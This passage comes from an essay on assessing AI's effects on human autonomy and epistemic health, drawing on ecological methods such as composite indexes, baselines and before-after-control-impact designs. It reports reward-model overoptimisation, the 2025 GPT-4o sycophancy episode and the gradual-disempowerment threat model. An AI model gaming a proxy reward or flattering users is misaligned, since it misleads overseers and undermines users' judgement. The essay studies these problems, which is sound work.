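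Until someone does this, assessors could follow EPA's practice of starting with cautious assumptions when data are scarce and replacing them as better data arrive. EPA also accepts expert judgement to connect a measure to an endpoint, and considers it as credible as a model if it has a sound scientific basis. For most AI endpoints, there is still little scientific basis for such judgements.

### Construct validity

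A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the concept it names. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). There is no perfect measure of a concept like anxiety to compare a new questionnaire with, so they proposed checking whether its scores behave as a theory of anxiety predicts. The scores should rise before an exam, correlate with other measures of anxiety, and correlate little with measures of unrelated things such as vocabulary.

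If HumanAgencyBench's category for encouraging learning is valid, its score should rise when a developer adds hints that make users work out an answer, and should stay the same when the assistant only adds "What do you think?" to a complete solution. The score should also agree with teachers' ratings of the same conversations. Agreement between two AI judges would be weaker evidence, because training may have led both to score the same phrases highly.

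Few benchmarks have had such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Many aim to measure concepts with contested definitions, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. If two assistants' scores differ by three points and nobody has estimated the margin of error, the difference may be due to chance.

A measure can have construct validity without predicting the protected value. The LC50 is a valid measure of how easily a chemical kills *Daphnia* in a tank, but that does not establish that it measures a river's health. Likewise, a valid score for an assistant's clarifying questions does not establish how much autonomy its users have.

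### Goodhart's law

Even a measure that predicts the endpoint well can stop doing so once people try to improve the measured value. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in the economy tended to collapse when governments used them for control. The law's best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

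A mild form of the problem occurs whenever someone picks the best scorer. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of an assistant's real quality and random error, and both vary equally. An assistant that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in quality, because random error tends to raise the top scores. Choosing by score still helps here, but less than it appears to.

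Training on the score can do more damage, because it can find behaviour that raises the score without improving the endpoint. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one AI model as the "gold" judge, trained a second to imitate its ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers to please the imitation. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best one, the gold score followed

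gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, a is the initial benefit, and b is how quickly the imitation becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for instance, it peaks at a distance of 5, and by 10 all the benefit has gone. An assessor who saw only the imitation's score would have no idea that the peak had passed.

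Something similar happened to a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that results on its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The ratings were informative about what users liked, but Sharma and colleagues found on Claude.ai that people also tend to approve of conversations that could undermine their autonomy.

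Although a pesticide cannot learn to pass a test, its maker can select chemicals that pass. *Daphnia magna* survives the insecticide imidacloprid at more than a thousand times the concentration that kills some mayflies. A company that screened new insecticides only on *Daphnia* would tend to keep the ones that spare *Daphnia*, regardless of their effect on mayflies, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. An AI developer that picks whichever version scores best on a public benchmark of autonomy would be in the same position.

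Developers can slow this down by not using some tests for training or for choosing between versions, and outside assessors can keep their test questions private. Neither precaution works forever, because developers still learn which kinds of behaviour score well. Repeating the trial with people after a major change in training is a more reliable check. If the benchmark score has risen by ten points but users make no better decisions on their own, the assessor should stop using the score as a substitute for those decisions, even if it predicted them well the year before.

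## Combining several measures into one index

Developers find it harder to game several measures than one, so an assessor may want to use a set of them. But some measures can improve while others worsen, and officials usually want to know whether things are getting better or worse overall. A composite index combines the measures into one number. Ecologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether such a number is meaningful as a measure of an ecosystem's "health". The term "epistemic health" uses the same metaphor, so their argument matters for AI too.

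### Multiplying vigour, organisation and resilience

In 1992 the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed the formula

health = vigour × organisation × resilience

with vigour in physical units and the other two on scales from 0 to 1. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, describe how to measure each part. Vigour is the easiest, because biologists already measure how much plant material an ecosystem produces in a year.

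Organisation depends on how many kinds of organism there are and how specialised their feeding is. One measure of it is average mutual information:

AMI = sum over all flows of p × log₂(p ÷ (s × c))

Here p is the share of all food that passes from a given source to a given consumer, s is the share that leaves that source, and c is the share that reaches that consumer. Suppose a food web has two plants and two grazers, with equal amounts of food leaving each plant and reaching each grazer. AMI is 1 if each grazer eats only one of the plants and 0 if both grazers eat both plants equally, even though the number of species is the same.

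Resilience is the largest stress from which the ecosystem can recover, divided by the time it takes to recover. Researchers estimate this with a simulation because measuring it directly would mean stressing a real bay until it collapsed.

Because the formula multiplies its parts, an ecosystem that scores zero on any part scores zero overall. Costanza and Mageau give examples of zero or low scores: ice or rock has no vigour, a lake overloaded with nutrients has little organisation, and a plantation has little resilience. When no part is zero, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. If fertiliser doubles the growth of algae in a lake and halves the lake's organisation, the lake's health score doesn't change.

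The 1999 paper plots organised flow against spare capacity for six estuaries, rather than reporting a single score, and looks for a balance between the two. On this plot, the fairly pristine Kromme estuary in South Africa appeared healthier than the polluted Swartkops. This is encouraging, but six estuaries are too few to separate the effect of pollution from natural differences.

### Adding up scores for fish

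In 1981, the ecologist James Karr introduced the index of biotic integrity for streams in the American Midwest. Biologists catch the fish in a stretch of stream and record 12 variables, which the online guide *Index of Biotic Integrity* sorts into three groups.

| Group | Variables in Karr's original index |
|---|---|
| Species richness and composition | Number of species in total, and of darters, sunfish, suckers and pollution-sensitive species; share of green sunfish, which tolerate poor conditions |
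| Food web | Shares of omnivores, insect-eating minnows and top predators |
| Abundance and condition | Number of fish; share of hybrids; share with disease, tumours, damaged fins or deformities |

The biologists compare each of the 12 variables with the value they would expect in a similar stream that people have barely disturbed. A variable scores 5 if it is close to the expected value, 3 if it differs somewhat and 1 if it differs a lot, so the total runs from 12 to 60.

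Karr (1996), in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*, argues that such an index detects damage that chemical monitoring misses, such as altered flow or a ruined streambed. He reserves "integrity" for places where the living community still resembles the one that evolved there. For farms and cities he prefers "health", which requires that people's use of a site does not degrade it for future use or harm other places. Most institutions that adopt AI are more like farms than like undisturbed sites. An assessment of a hospital could therefore ask whether its current use of AI will leave it able to train doctors in ten years, rather than whether it still works as it did in 1990.

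### Suter's critique

Glenn Suter, who gave ecologists their early definition of an endpoint, attacked both kinds of index in *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes*, published in *Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry* in 1993. Almost twenty years later, Suter saw members of a review panel disagree about the paper, according to Soderlund (2013) in *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor*, a blog post on EPA's website.

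Suter starts by arguing that ecosystems do not have health because they are not organisms. Even with people, he says, doctors predict, diagnose and treat particular diseases and injuries rather than calculating an index of health.

His other objections concern the arithmetic. An index that combines growth, diversity and recovery time has meaningless units. If a lake produces 500 grams of carbon per square metre and scores 0.8 for organisation and 0.5 for resilience, Costanza's formula gives 200 grams, which doesn't correspond to any actual quantity of carbon.

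Assessors also cannot predict an index's score, which matters because regulators have to judge a pesticide before farmers use it. A toxicologist can estimate how a new chemical will affect trout survival, but has no test for how it will affect an index.

Good values can also mask a bad one, which Suter calls eclipsing. If a stream looks undisturbed except that a third of its fish have tumours, it scores 5 on eleven variables and 1 on the twelfth, for a total of 56 out of 60.

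Finally, the score doesn't show what went wrong. A stream that scores 3 on all twelve measures has a total of 36. So does one with six top scores and six bottom scores, though the two probably need different repairs. Suter wanted assessors to report the ecosystem's actual responses instead. He thought the only advantage of an index was that it reduces those responses to one number with a reasonable name.

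### How well the replies work

The ecologist David Rapport answered Suter and other critics two years later in *Ecosystem Health* (Rapport 1995). He agreed that ecosystems are not organisms and are "feebly" controlled by comparison, but replied that nobody has to take a metaphor literally. Ecosystems have enough internal order to break down under stress, and ecologists can look, as a doctor would, for recognisable signs of breakdown, such as fewer species, smaller dominant organisms and more disease.

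This answers the objection to the word. Suter's point about doctors is also too sweeping, because they do use some composite scores. Midwives rate a newborn from 0 to 10 on the Apgar score, which adds points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. A low total means they should act at once, and they can see which sign is poor because they have just scored it. So a composite can help people decide quickly where to look.

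The reply cannot supply a standard for good condition. Other critics had complained that ecosystems vary too much to have a normal state. Rapport points out that medicine has fewer fixed norms than people think, since heart rate and blood pressure vary widely even in one person, and that some regions have enough lakes to show how much lakes normally differ. But he also gives a case that more data would not settle. The fish community of the lower Great Lakes is now dominated by introduced salmon, alewife and smelt, and it seems able to sustain itself. Rapport concludes that judging whether it is healthy requires criteria beyond the particular form the system takes. He accepts that social values help set those criteria, within the limits of what keeps the ecosystem working, and replies that values also play a part in judging human health.

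A newsroom that checks every claim with an AI system could be as stable as one whose reporters check claims themselves. Before calling it healthy, an assessor would have to decide whether it matters that reporters can check claims without AI, which can't be determined from an index.

Karr answers the charges of eclipsing and poor diagnosis by keeping the components. He says a well-made index puts complex information into a single number "while preserving information about each biological attribute". If the biologists publish all 12 scores with the total, anyone can find the tumours. This answers the complaint about diagnosis as far as the data allow, although nobody can tell from a tumour alone which chemical caused it. It answers the complaint about eclipsing only if the people who decide look at the components, because under a rule that passes any stream with a total of 50 or more, the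 stream with the tumours still passes.

Karr's index also handles units better than Costanza's. Each score measures how far the stream is from an undisturbed one, so the total at least measures departure from a known state. But adding the scores treats a drop from 5 to 3 as equally important for every variable, so the loss of some sunfish counts as much as a rise in tumours.

None of these replies answers the objection about prediction. A biologist might forecast how many fish species a new dam would eliminate and then work out the index total, but the forecast would come from knowledge about fish, and the index would add nothing to it. Karr compares his method to economic indexes such as the Index of Leading Economic Indicators, but economists can check that index against later recessions. Rapport asks for the same kind of check in ecology, to see whether ecosystems break down after the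 indicators point to breakdown. He also warns against using indicators that reflect the same underlying condition, such as nutrient levels and plant growth, because an index that includes both counts one problem twice.

The remaining defence of an index is that a single number is easy to understand. Karr values this for policymakers and citizens. EPA refused to accept "integrity" itself as an endpoint, but it lists communication with both groups among the steps in building such an index. Soderlund reasonably argues that "ecosystem health" is a poor scientific tool because it doesn't provide measurable goals, but that it helps scientists talk to the public. By that standard, an index may appear in the headline of a report, but decisions should be based on its components.

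### What an average assumes

Suppose a regulator scores two hospitals from 0 to 100 on five things: patients' understanding of their treatment, their chance to contest a decision, their access to a human doctor, the staff's willingness to challenge the AI, and the staff's ability to work without it. The first hospital scores 80 on all five. The second scores 100 on the first three, 95 on the fourth and 5 on the fifth. Both hospitals average 80, even though the second hospital's staff can hardly manage when the AI is down.

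| Rule | First hospital | Second hospital | What it assumes about trading one value for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by five) | 80 | 80 | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | 80 | 54 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another |
| Minimum | 80 | 5 | Nothing makes up for the worst score |

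The calculation for the second hospital's geometric mean is

(100 × 100 × 100 × 95 × 5)^(1/5) ≈ 54

Under this rule, a one-point gain counts for more when the score is low. Raising the second hospital's lowest score from 5 to 6 would offset a fall of about 17 points in one of its perfect scores. Under the arithmetic mean, it would offset a fall of one point.

Each rule for combining measures implies a moral judgment about which losses to patients can be offset by which gains. The arithmetic mean suits measures of things that can replace each other, such as two ways to reach a doctor. It suits unaided skill and informed consent poorly, because understanding a consent form doesn't help a patient who dies in a power cut because the doctor can't work without AI. Weights don't remove the problem, because even if the regulator counts unaided skill double, a two-point gain on another measure still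 offsets each point of skill lost.

The geometric mean has another advantage when scores measure change over time. Ecologists often set each species' numbers at 100 in a base year and average the results. *Desirable mathematical properties of indicators for biodiversity change* (van Strien, Soldaat and Gregory, 2012) points out that if one species then doubles and another halves, the arithmetic mean rises to 125 while the geometric mean stays at 100. The arithmetic result also depends on the choice of base year. With the earlier year set at 100, the average rises by 25%. With the later year set at 100, the two species began at 50 and 200, so their average falls from 125 to 100, a drop of 20%.

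This example comes from a wider comparison by van Strien and colleagues, who applied tests from the economics of price indexes to ten ways of summarising biodiversity. One test is that the index should fall if every species declines. The Shannon index, a common measure of diversity, fails this test because it depends only on the species' relative shares. An index of media diversity built the same way would not change if every newspaper in a country lost half its reporters.

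The geometric mean did best overall, but it works poorly when species appear or disappear, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. The minimum has a similar weakness, because it depends entirely on one measure, which may be the least reliable. It also tends to fall as assessors add measures, since each one is another chance of a bad result.

### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, built by the MIT Media Lab and partners at several other universities, is the largest composite of this kind for AI so far. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) collects 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench. A model passes the 460 positive metrics by doing something helpful, such as inviting users to reason for themselves, and the 349 negative metrics by avoiding something harmful, such as flattery.

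For each metric, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user in conversations of up to six turns and pressured the assistant to fail. Testing ten assistants on 809 metrics, with six scenario versions per metric, produced 48,540 conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred.

The assistants passed 68.7% of the tests of helpful behaviour and 53.1% of the tests of harm avoidance. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they passed 45.9% and 16.3% respectively. These are stress tests, so the pass rates don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

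The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.667

That is respectable, but the 19 outside experts saw only 18 of the 809 metrics. When several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of them agreed in 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether an assistant had supported learning step by step. On such a metric, the judge may have no settled human verdict to match. The judge was also one of the ten models in the ranking, where it and another GPT-5.6 model, Terra, took the top two places for helpful behaviour. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, and an overall agreement rate does not rule out this bias.

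Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked how much the ranking depends on the weights. Their main results count every conversation equally, which lets the biggest benchmarks dominate. Two of them, KORA and the Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. The alternative is to count every benchmark equally, but then a benchmark with one negative metric has as much influence as the Stanford taxonomy with its 109. The order for helpful behaviour was the same either way. For harm avoidance, two of the top five, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, swapped places:

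| Model | Harm avoidance, conversations equal | Rank | Harm avoidance, benchmarks equal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 | 55.9% | 5 |

The changes are modest. Under equal benchmark weights, less than a point separates second place from fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Flash comes last under both schemes. Models that did well at being helpful also tended to do well at avoiding harm (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the totals reflect some general difference in quality between assistants. But the totals are a poor guide to particular uses. For example, GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten on helpful behaviour overall but first on support for creativity. On helpful financial behaviour, the models' order was closer to the reverse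 of their order on everything else.

Neither set of weights is based on a judgement about what matters to people. Existing benchmarks overlap heavily and mostly concern mental and emotional wellbeing, so wellbeing gets extra influence because researchers have studied it most. The weights also don't reflect severity. Calling a user by a pet name counts as one failed test, and so does encouraging a user to withdraw from other people.

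Of Suter's criticisms, ImpactBench best addresses the one about diagnosis, because a reader can trace a total to a category, then to a metric and the conversations behind it. In one conversation, a user was weighing a job offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began with questions and a way to compare the options, but when the user demanded a definite answer it replied "Turn down this offer", then backed down when challenged. A developer can work on correcting that behavior. Tracing scores this way also exposes faults in the benchmark. All ten models scored zero on one set of negative metrics, about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the scoring needs an audit before anyone attributes the zeros to the models. Had they used a geometric mean across benchmarks, that set would have reduced every model's harm-avoidance score to zero.

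The objection about prediction also applies less to the benchmark than to a river index, because a developer can test a new model before releasing it. But the developer learns only the model's score, and simulated conversations have a mixed record of predicting what happens to real users.

Eclipsing remains a problem because ImpactBench presents its results to the public as an "AI Nutrition Label", with an overall grade above the category grades. Its designers say they don't want to impose a single weighting, but an overall grade requires one. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, on scores of 0.71 and 0.69. A parent who wanted a homework helper and read only the overall grade would pick Luna, which has an F for promoting learning, over Sonnet, which has a D−. Those are also each model's lowest grades in the published comparison, so a label that led with each model's worst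 category would reverse their order.

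## From individuals to society: baselines, causes and aggregation

ImpactBench grades how an assistant treats one simulated user at a time. Even if its grades perfectly predicted the effect on real users, they would not show whether a country's doctors or voters had changed, or whether AI was the cause. To find that out, an assessor has to estimate what the country would be like without AI, just as an ecologist studying a polluted river has to estimate what it would be like without the pollution.

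### Finding a reference condition

Ecologists compare a site's present state with a baseline they call the reference condition. They usually prefer to set it by sampling similar places that people have barely disturbed, as in Karr's fish index. *Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams* also lists historical records, expert judgement, models that extrapolate from measured sites, and the spread of conditions across a region's streams. It notes that the choice of baseline can change the assessment. A farmland stream may look healthy compared with its neighbours but badly degraded compared with a forest stream.

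Undisturbed places are often missing where assessors most need them. The State of Oregon (2004) uses minimally disturbed streams where it can, but in heavily altered regions it may use historical conditions or the "best available" sites instead, so a region where all the streams are damaged gets an easier standard.

Kilgour and Stanfield (2006) tried to avoid this in the Canadian part of the Lake Ontario region, which has few undisturbed streams. They worked out how stream condition changes with the share of land under roads, roofs and other hard surfaces, then used the relationship to "hindcast" each stream's condition under less development. The gap between the hindcast and the present condition is the estimated damage. The method cannot predict conditions outside the range of the data.

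An assessor could estimate radiologists' unaided accuracy by comparing hospitals that use AI on different shares of their scans. But if every hospital uses it on at least 40% of scans, the data don't support an estimate for zero use. The hospitals that use AI least probably also have less money, which itself affects accuracy.

### Shifting baselines

Historical records matter because memory is a poor substitute for them. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones. Pauly recalled a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. The tuna had gone by 1995, but scientists had no way to include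 such stories in their models.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Younger fishers had seen less decline only because stocks were already lower when they started. ICES's *Changing perceptions* explains that the same mistake affects judgments of recovery. A species can look restored against a recent baseline even though it was once far more abundant, and nobody can tell whether a target has been met without knowing the species' past numbers.

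With AI, a baseline could shift within a few years. A student who started university in 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT came out. She has little experience of adult work without chatbots, so she would struggle to judge whether they have made her worse at building an argument. Researchers who take their first measurements now will have a similar problem.

People can also misremember the past as better than it was. After a decade of social media and two years of a pandemic, the public's epistemic health in 2022 was already far from perfect. An assessor should name the date of the baseline and use records from that date where they exist. For example, a medical school could compare this year's trainees with those of 2019 by giving them the same test. Most of what matters to autonomy was never tested this way, so the best remaining baseline is a measurement made this year.

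### Comparing before and after, with and without

A baseline shows that something changed but not why. To separate causes, ecologists use before-after-control-impact (BACI) designs, which measure an exposed place and a similar unexposed one before and after the exposure begins.

Researchers at the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario began observing a lake in 1999, then for three years added very low levels of the synthetic oestrogen in birth control pills, which also reaches rivers through sewage. According to the University of Oslo, male fish became feminised and the fish population nearly died out. Karen Kidd and colleagues, who reported the collapse of the lake's fathead minnows in 2007, had counts from before the dosing and from untreated lakes nearby, so they could rule out a run of bad winters as the cause.

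The basic calculation is

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The Polish colonoscopy study measured only the change at centres that had introduced AI, where unaided detection fell 6 points, from 28.4% to 22.4%. If detection at similar centres without AI had fallen from 27% to 24% over the same months, the loss due to AI would be 3 points, half the apparent loss. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give a gap of 1.6 points, which understates the effect by nearly half.

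BACI assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the exposure. Frank and Sudarshan made the same assumption about Indian districts with and without vultures. Nobody can verify this assumption directly, but several measurements before the exposure will show whether the groups were already diverging.

Researchers often skip the extra work. Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, found randomised or BACI designs in just 23% of studies of conservation measures and 36% of studies of social programmes. When they applied different designs to the same environmental data, whether the result was statistically significant depended on the design for roughly 30% of the outcomes. They divide the error in any estimate into bias from the design, bias from the statistical model and random noise. More data reduces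 only the noise, so a company with a billion chat logs but no comparison group can still produce a precise estimate that is wrong.

Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems*, pooled 53 experiments that reduced stream flow. Measured effects were about 2.1 times as large in before-after-control-impact (BACI) experiments as in simple before-and-after comparisons, and 1.7 times as large as in comparisons between sites. Haristoy and colleagues conclude that weak designs have hidden much of the damage from drought. That may be right, but the designs came from different experiments, and they acknowledge that the BACI ones may also have differed in scale or equipment. Christie and colleagues compared designs on the same data and found that BACI and a plain comparison of sites produced very similar results under one common method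 of analysis. A better design won't always show a larger effect, but an assessor who uses a weak one doesn't know whether it overstates or understates the effect.

### Why AI leaves so few controls

More than a billion people use AI, but usage varies widely between countries. In their February 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some people are therefore unexposed, but comparing Denmark with a country where few people have reliable internet access would mostly measure the difference in wealth.

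Within a country, the comparison group usually contains users too. If people who don't use AI are unaffected by it, then

measured difference = true effect × (share of users in the exposed group − share of users in the comparison group)

If 80% of one group and 50% of the other use AI, a true loss of 10 points in some skill appears as a 3-point difference between the groups, and a study needs about eleven times as many people to detect it. In practice the loss would be even harder to detect, because AI also affects non-users indirectly.

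People choose whether to use AI, so simply comparing heavy and light users mixes the effect of AI with their reasons for using it. Phones, short videos and the aftermath of the pandemic were also affecting the same people at the same time.

The "before" period may also be an unreliable baseline. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to take it over. If students abandon translation courses two years before a translation agency buys an AI system, the agency's pool of skilled applicants starts to shrink before exposure begins. A BACI study that starts in the year before the purchase would use the reduced pool as its baseline and underestimate the loss.

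The stressor also keeps changing. Model releases could in principle help identify causes, since each one changes everyone's exposure on a known date. But the rise in disempowering conversations on Claude.ai in 2025 was too gradual to attribute to particular releases.

### Staggered access, withdrawal, outages and early panels

Social media researchers have dealt with some of these problems. Starting in 2004, Facebook opened to American colleges in groups. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived. Because whole colleges got access together, the comparison included the effect on students whose friends had joined, which a trial that randomised individuals would miss.

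AI developers tend to release a chatbot to everyone on the same day, so researchers can mostly no longer compare earlier and later users among the general public. They can still do so in organisations. A health service that plans to install AI in 60 hospitals over two years could draw lots for the order and test the staff's unaided skill in all 60 before it starts. Apart from the testing, this would add little to the cost of installation, but staff in the waiting hospitals could still use chatbots on their own phones, which could weaken the comparison.

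*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with most of the gain among less skilled workers. During occasional outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learnt from its suggestions, the opposite of what the Polish study suggests about doctors.

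An outage is informative only if someone has that earlier baseline. Poor work during an outage may just mean that staff were caught unprepared. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 shows how fragile such evidence can be. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub halved for two working days, then recovered as more people used tools to get around the block. Their later analysis, with more users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. Neither analysis is strong evidence about autonomy, because a few weeks of patchy blocking would do little to restore it.

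Researchers can also measure a product's effects by paying people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users. They randomly selected some of those willing to quit for about $100 and paid them to stay off Facebook for four weeks before an American election. Those who left were slightly happier and less polarised, but knew less about the news. An assessment of epistemic health would therefore have found a benefit if its endpoint was polarisation and a harm if it was knowledge of the news.

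A similar trial with chatbots would be cheap and useful, but it would measure the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of starting. If a skill takes two years to relearn, a month without AI will show no recovery, and a careless reader could conclude that AI had done no damage. People who quit would also still live among colleagues, journalists and officials who use AI, so a withdrawal experiment on individuals cannot detect a change in their society.

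Panels that started before the technology arrived avoid some of these problems. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers about chatbots to government records of their jobs and pay that began well before ChatGPT. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2%. This is strong evidence about Danish pay up to 2024, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now. The study was possible because tax offices have recorded wages for decades, but no office has kept records of people's ability to judge arguments for themselves.

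Of these methods, randomising the order of introduction and testing beforehand is the most informative, because it handles self-selection and can cover a whole workplace. A panel is the next best option when nobody can control access. Outages and withdrawals are better suited to measuring how much people currently depend on AI.

### When a group changes more or less than its members

Even if an assessor shows that AI has harmed many individuals, the group may still be fine. Male fish were feminised in the Ontario lake where the population collapsed, and feminised males are also common in English rivers that receive sewage. Yet *Populations of a cyprinid fish are self-sustaining despite widespread feminization of males* reports that the roach in those rivers were still breeding successfully. It suggests that the wild fish may have received less oestrogen than fish in experiments, or that some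 of the oestrogen had bound to particles.

Groups can also compensate for individual losses, so adding up those losses can exaggerate the harm. In the drought experiments with BACI designs, Haristoy and colleagues found effects about 1.5 times weaker on whole ecosystems than on single populations. When one species declines, a competitor may take over its food and role. Similarly, a hospital might lose little if half its radiologists can no longer work unaided, as long as the other half are on duty when the AI fails.

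In other cases, measuring individuals would miss the harm entirely, because the attribute belongs to the group rather than to any one member. Examples are the sex ratio of a fish population, the diversity of opinion among voters, and the accuracy of a collective judgement. When many people estimate something and their errors are independent, the errors largely cancel in the average. They cancel much less if everyone consulted the same source.

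Let N people each make a typical error of s (the standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The average adds up N individual variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, one for each ordered pair of people, and divides the total by N²:

variance of the average = [N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²] ÷ N² = s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ N]

The second term shrinks as the group grows. The first does not, however many people take part.

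Imagine that 1,000 residents each estimate the cost of a flood barrier, and that each is typically wrong by £10 million.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Typical error of the average | Number of independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.3 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | £1.0 million | 91 |
| 0.1 | £3.2 million | 10 |
| 0.3 | £5.5 million | 3 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 makes the average about ten times less accurate, even though no resident becomes less accurate. If a chatbot halved each person's error to £5 million but raised the correlation to 0.1, a test of individual accuracy would show a clear improvement, while the typical error of the average would rise fivefold to £1.6 million.

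The formula assumes that people are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the group has no constant bias towards high or low answers. It matters mainly where a society pools many judgements, as in elections, markets and forecasts. Three doctors who discuss one patient lose only about a tenth of their accuracy when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.1. People's errors were already correlated before AI because they read the same newspapers, so an assessor needs to measure the change in r.

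The assessor could measure this by asking a panel to estimate a hundred quantities that will become known later, such as next month's inflation, and calculating how closely the members' errors move together. The assessor could randomly give some panellists an AI assistant and others a search engine without AI answers, then compare the two groups. Letting people use different assistants may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

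### Gradual disempowerment

In the best-known argument about AI and society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. No test of individuals would reveal this loss.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems serve people fairly well, though imperfectly, and offer two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and boycotting. The systems also need people to work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is more important and easier to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it. A café's customers have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their labour. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers, and a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies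 have had limits, because they weakened the communities that spread them.

If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in each of these roles, the dependence ends, and the deliberate steering weakens with it. Workers who are easy to replace gain little from a strike. Competition discourages companies and countries from holding back, because those that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

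Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues more generally that harms such as disinformation and unemployment could do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales argues only that this is plausible. If it is right, every endpoint could stay within its limit while the combination became dangerous.

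People might also grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Neither GDP nor life satisfaction would then give a warning, so the argument needs its own endpoints. Most of the measures in the table come from their suggestions, and the one about public revenue follows from their argument about taxation.

| Entity | Attribute | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
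|---|---|---|---|
| A country's workers | The economy's need for their labour | Labour's share of GDP, and AI's share | Workers may own shares in the companies that replace them |
| Managers of large companies | Control of major decisions | Share of decisions that AI systems mainly make | A manager may sign whatever the system proposes |
| A country's public | Influence over culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly made | A film-maker may direct an AI tool closely |
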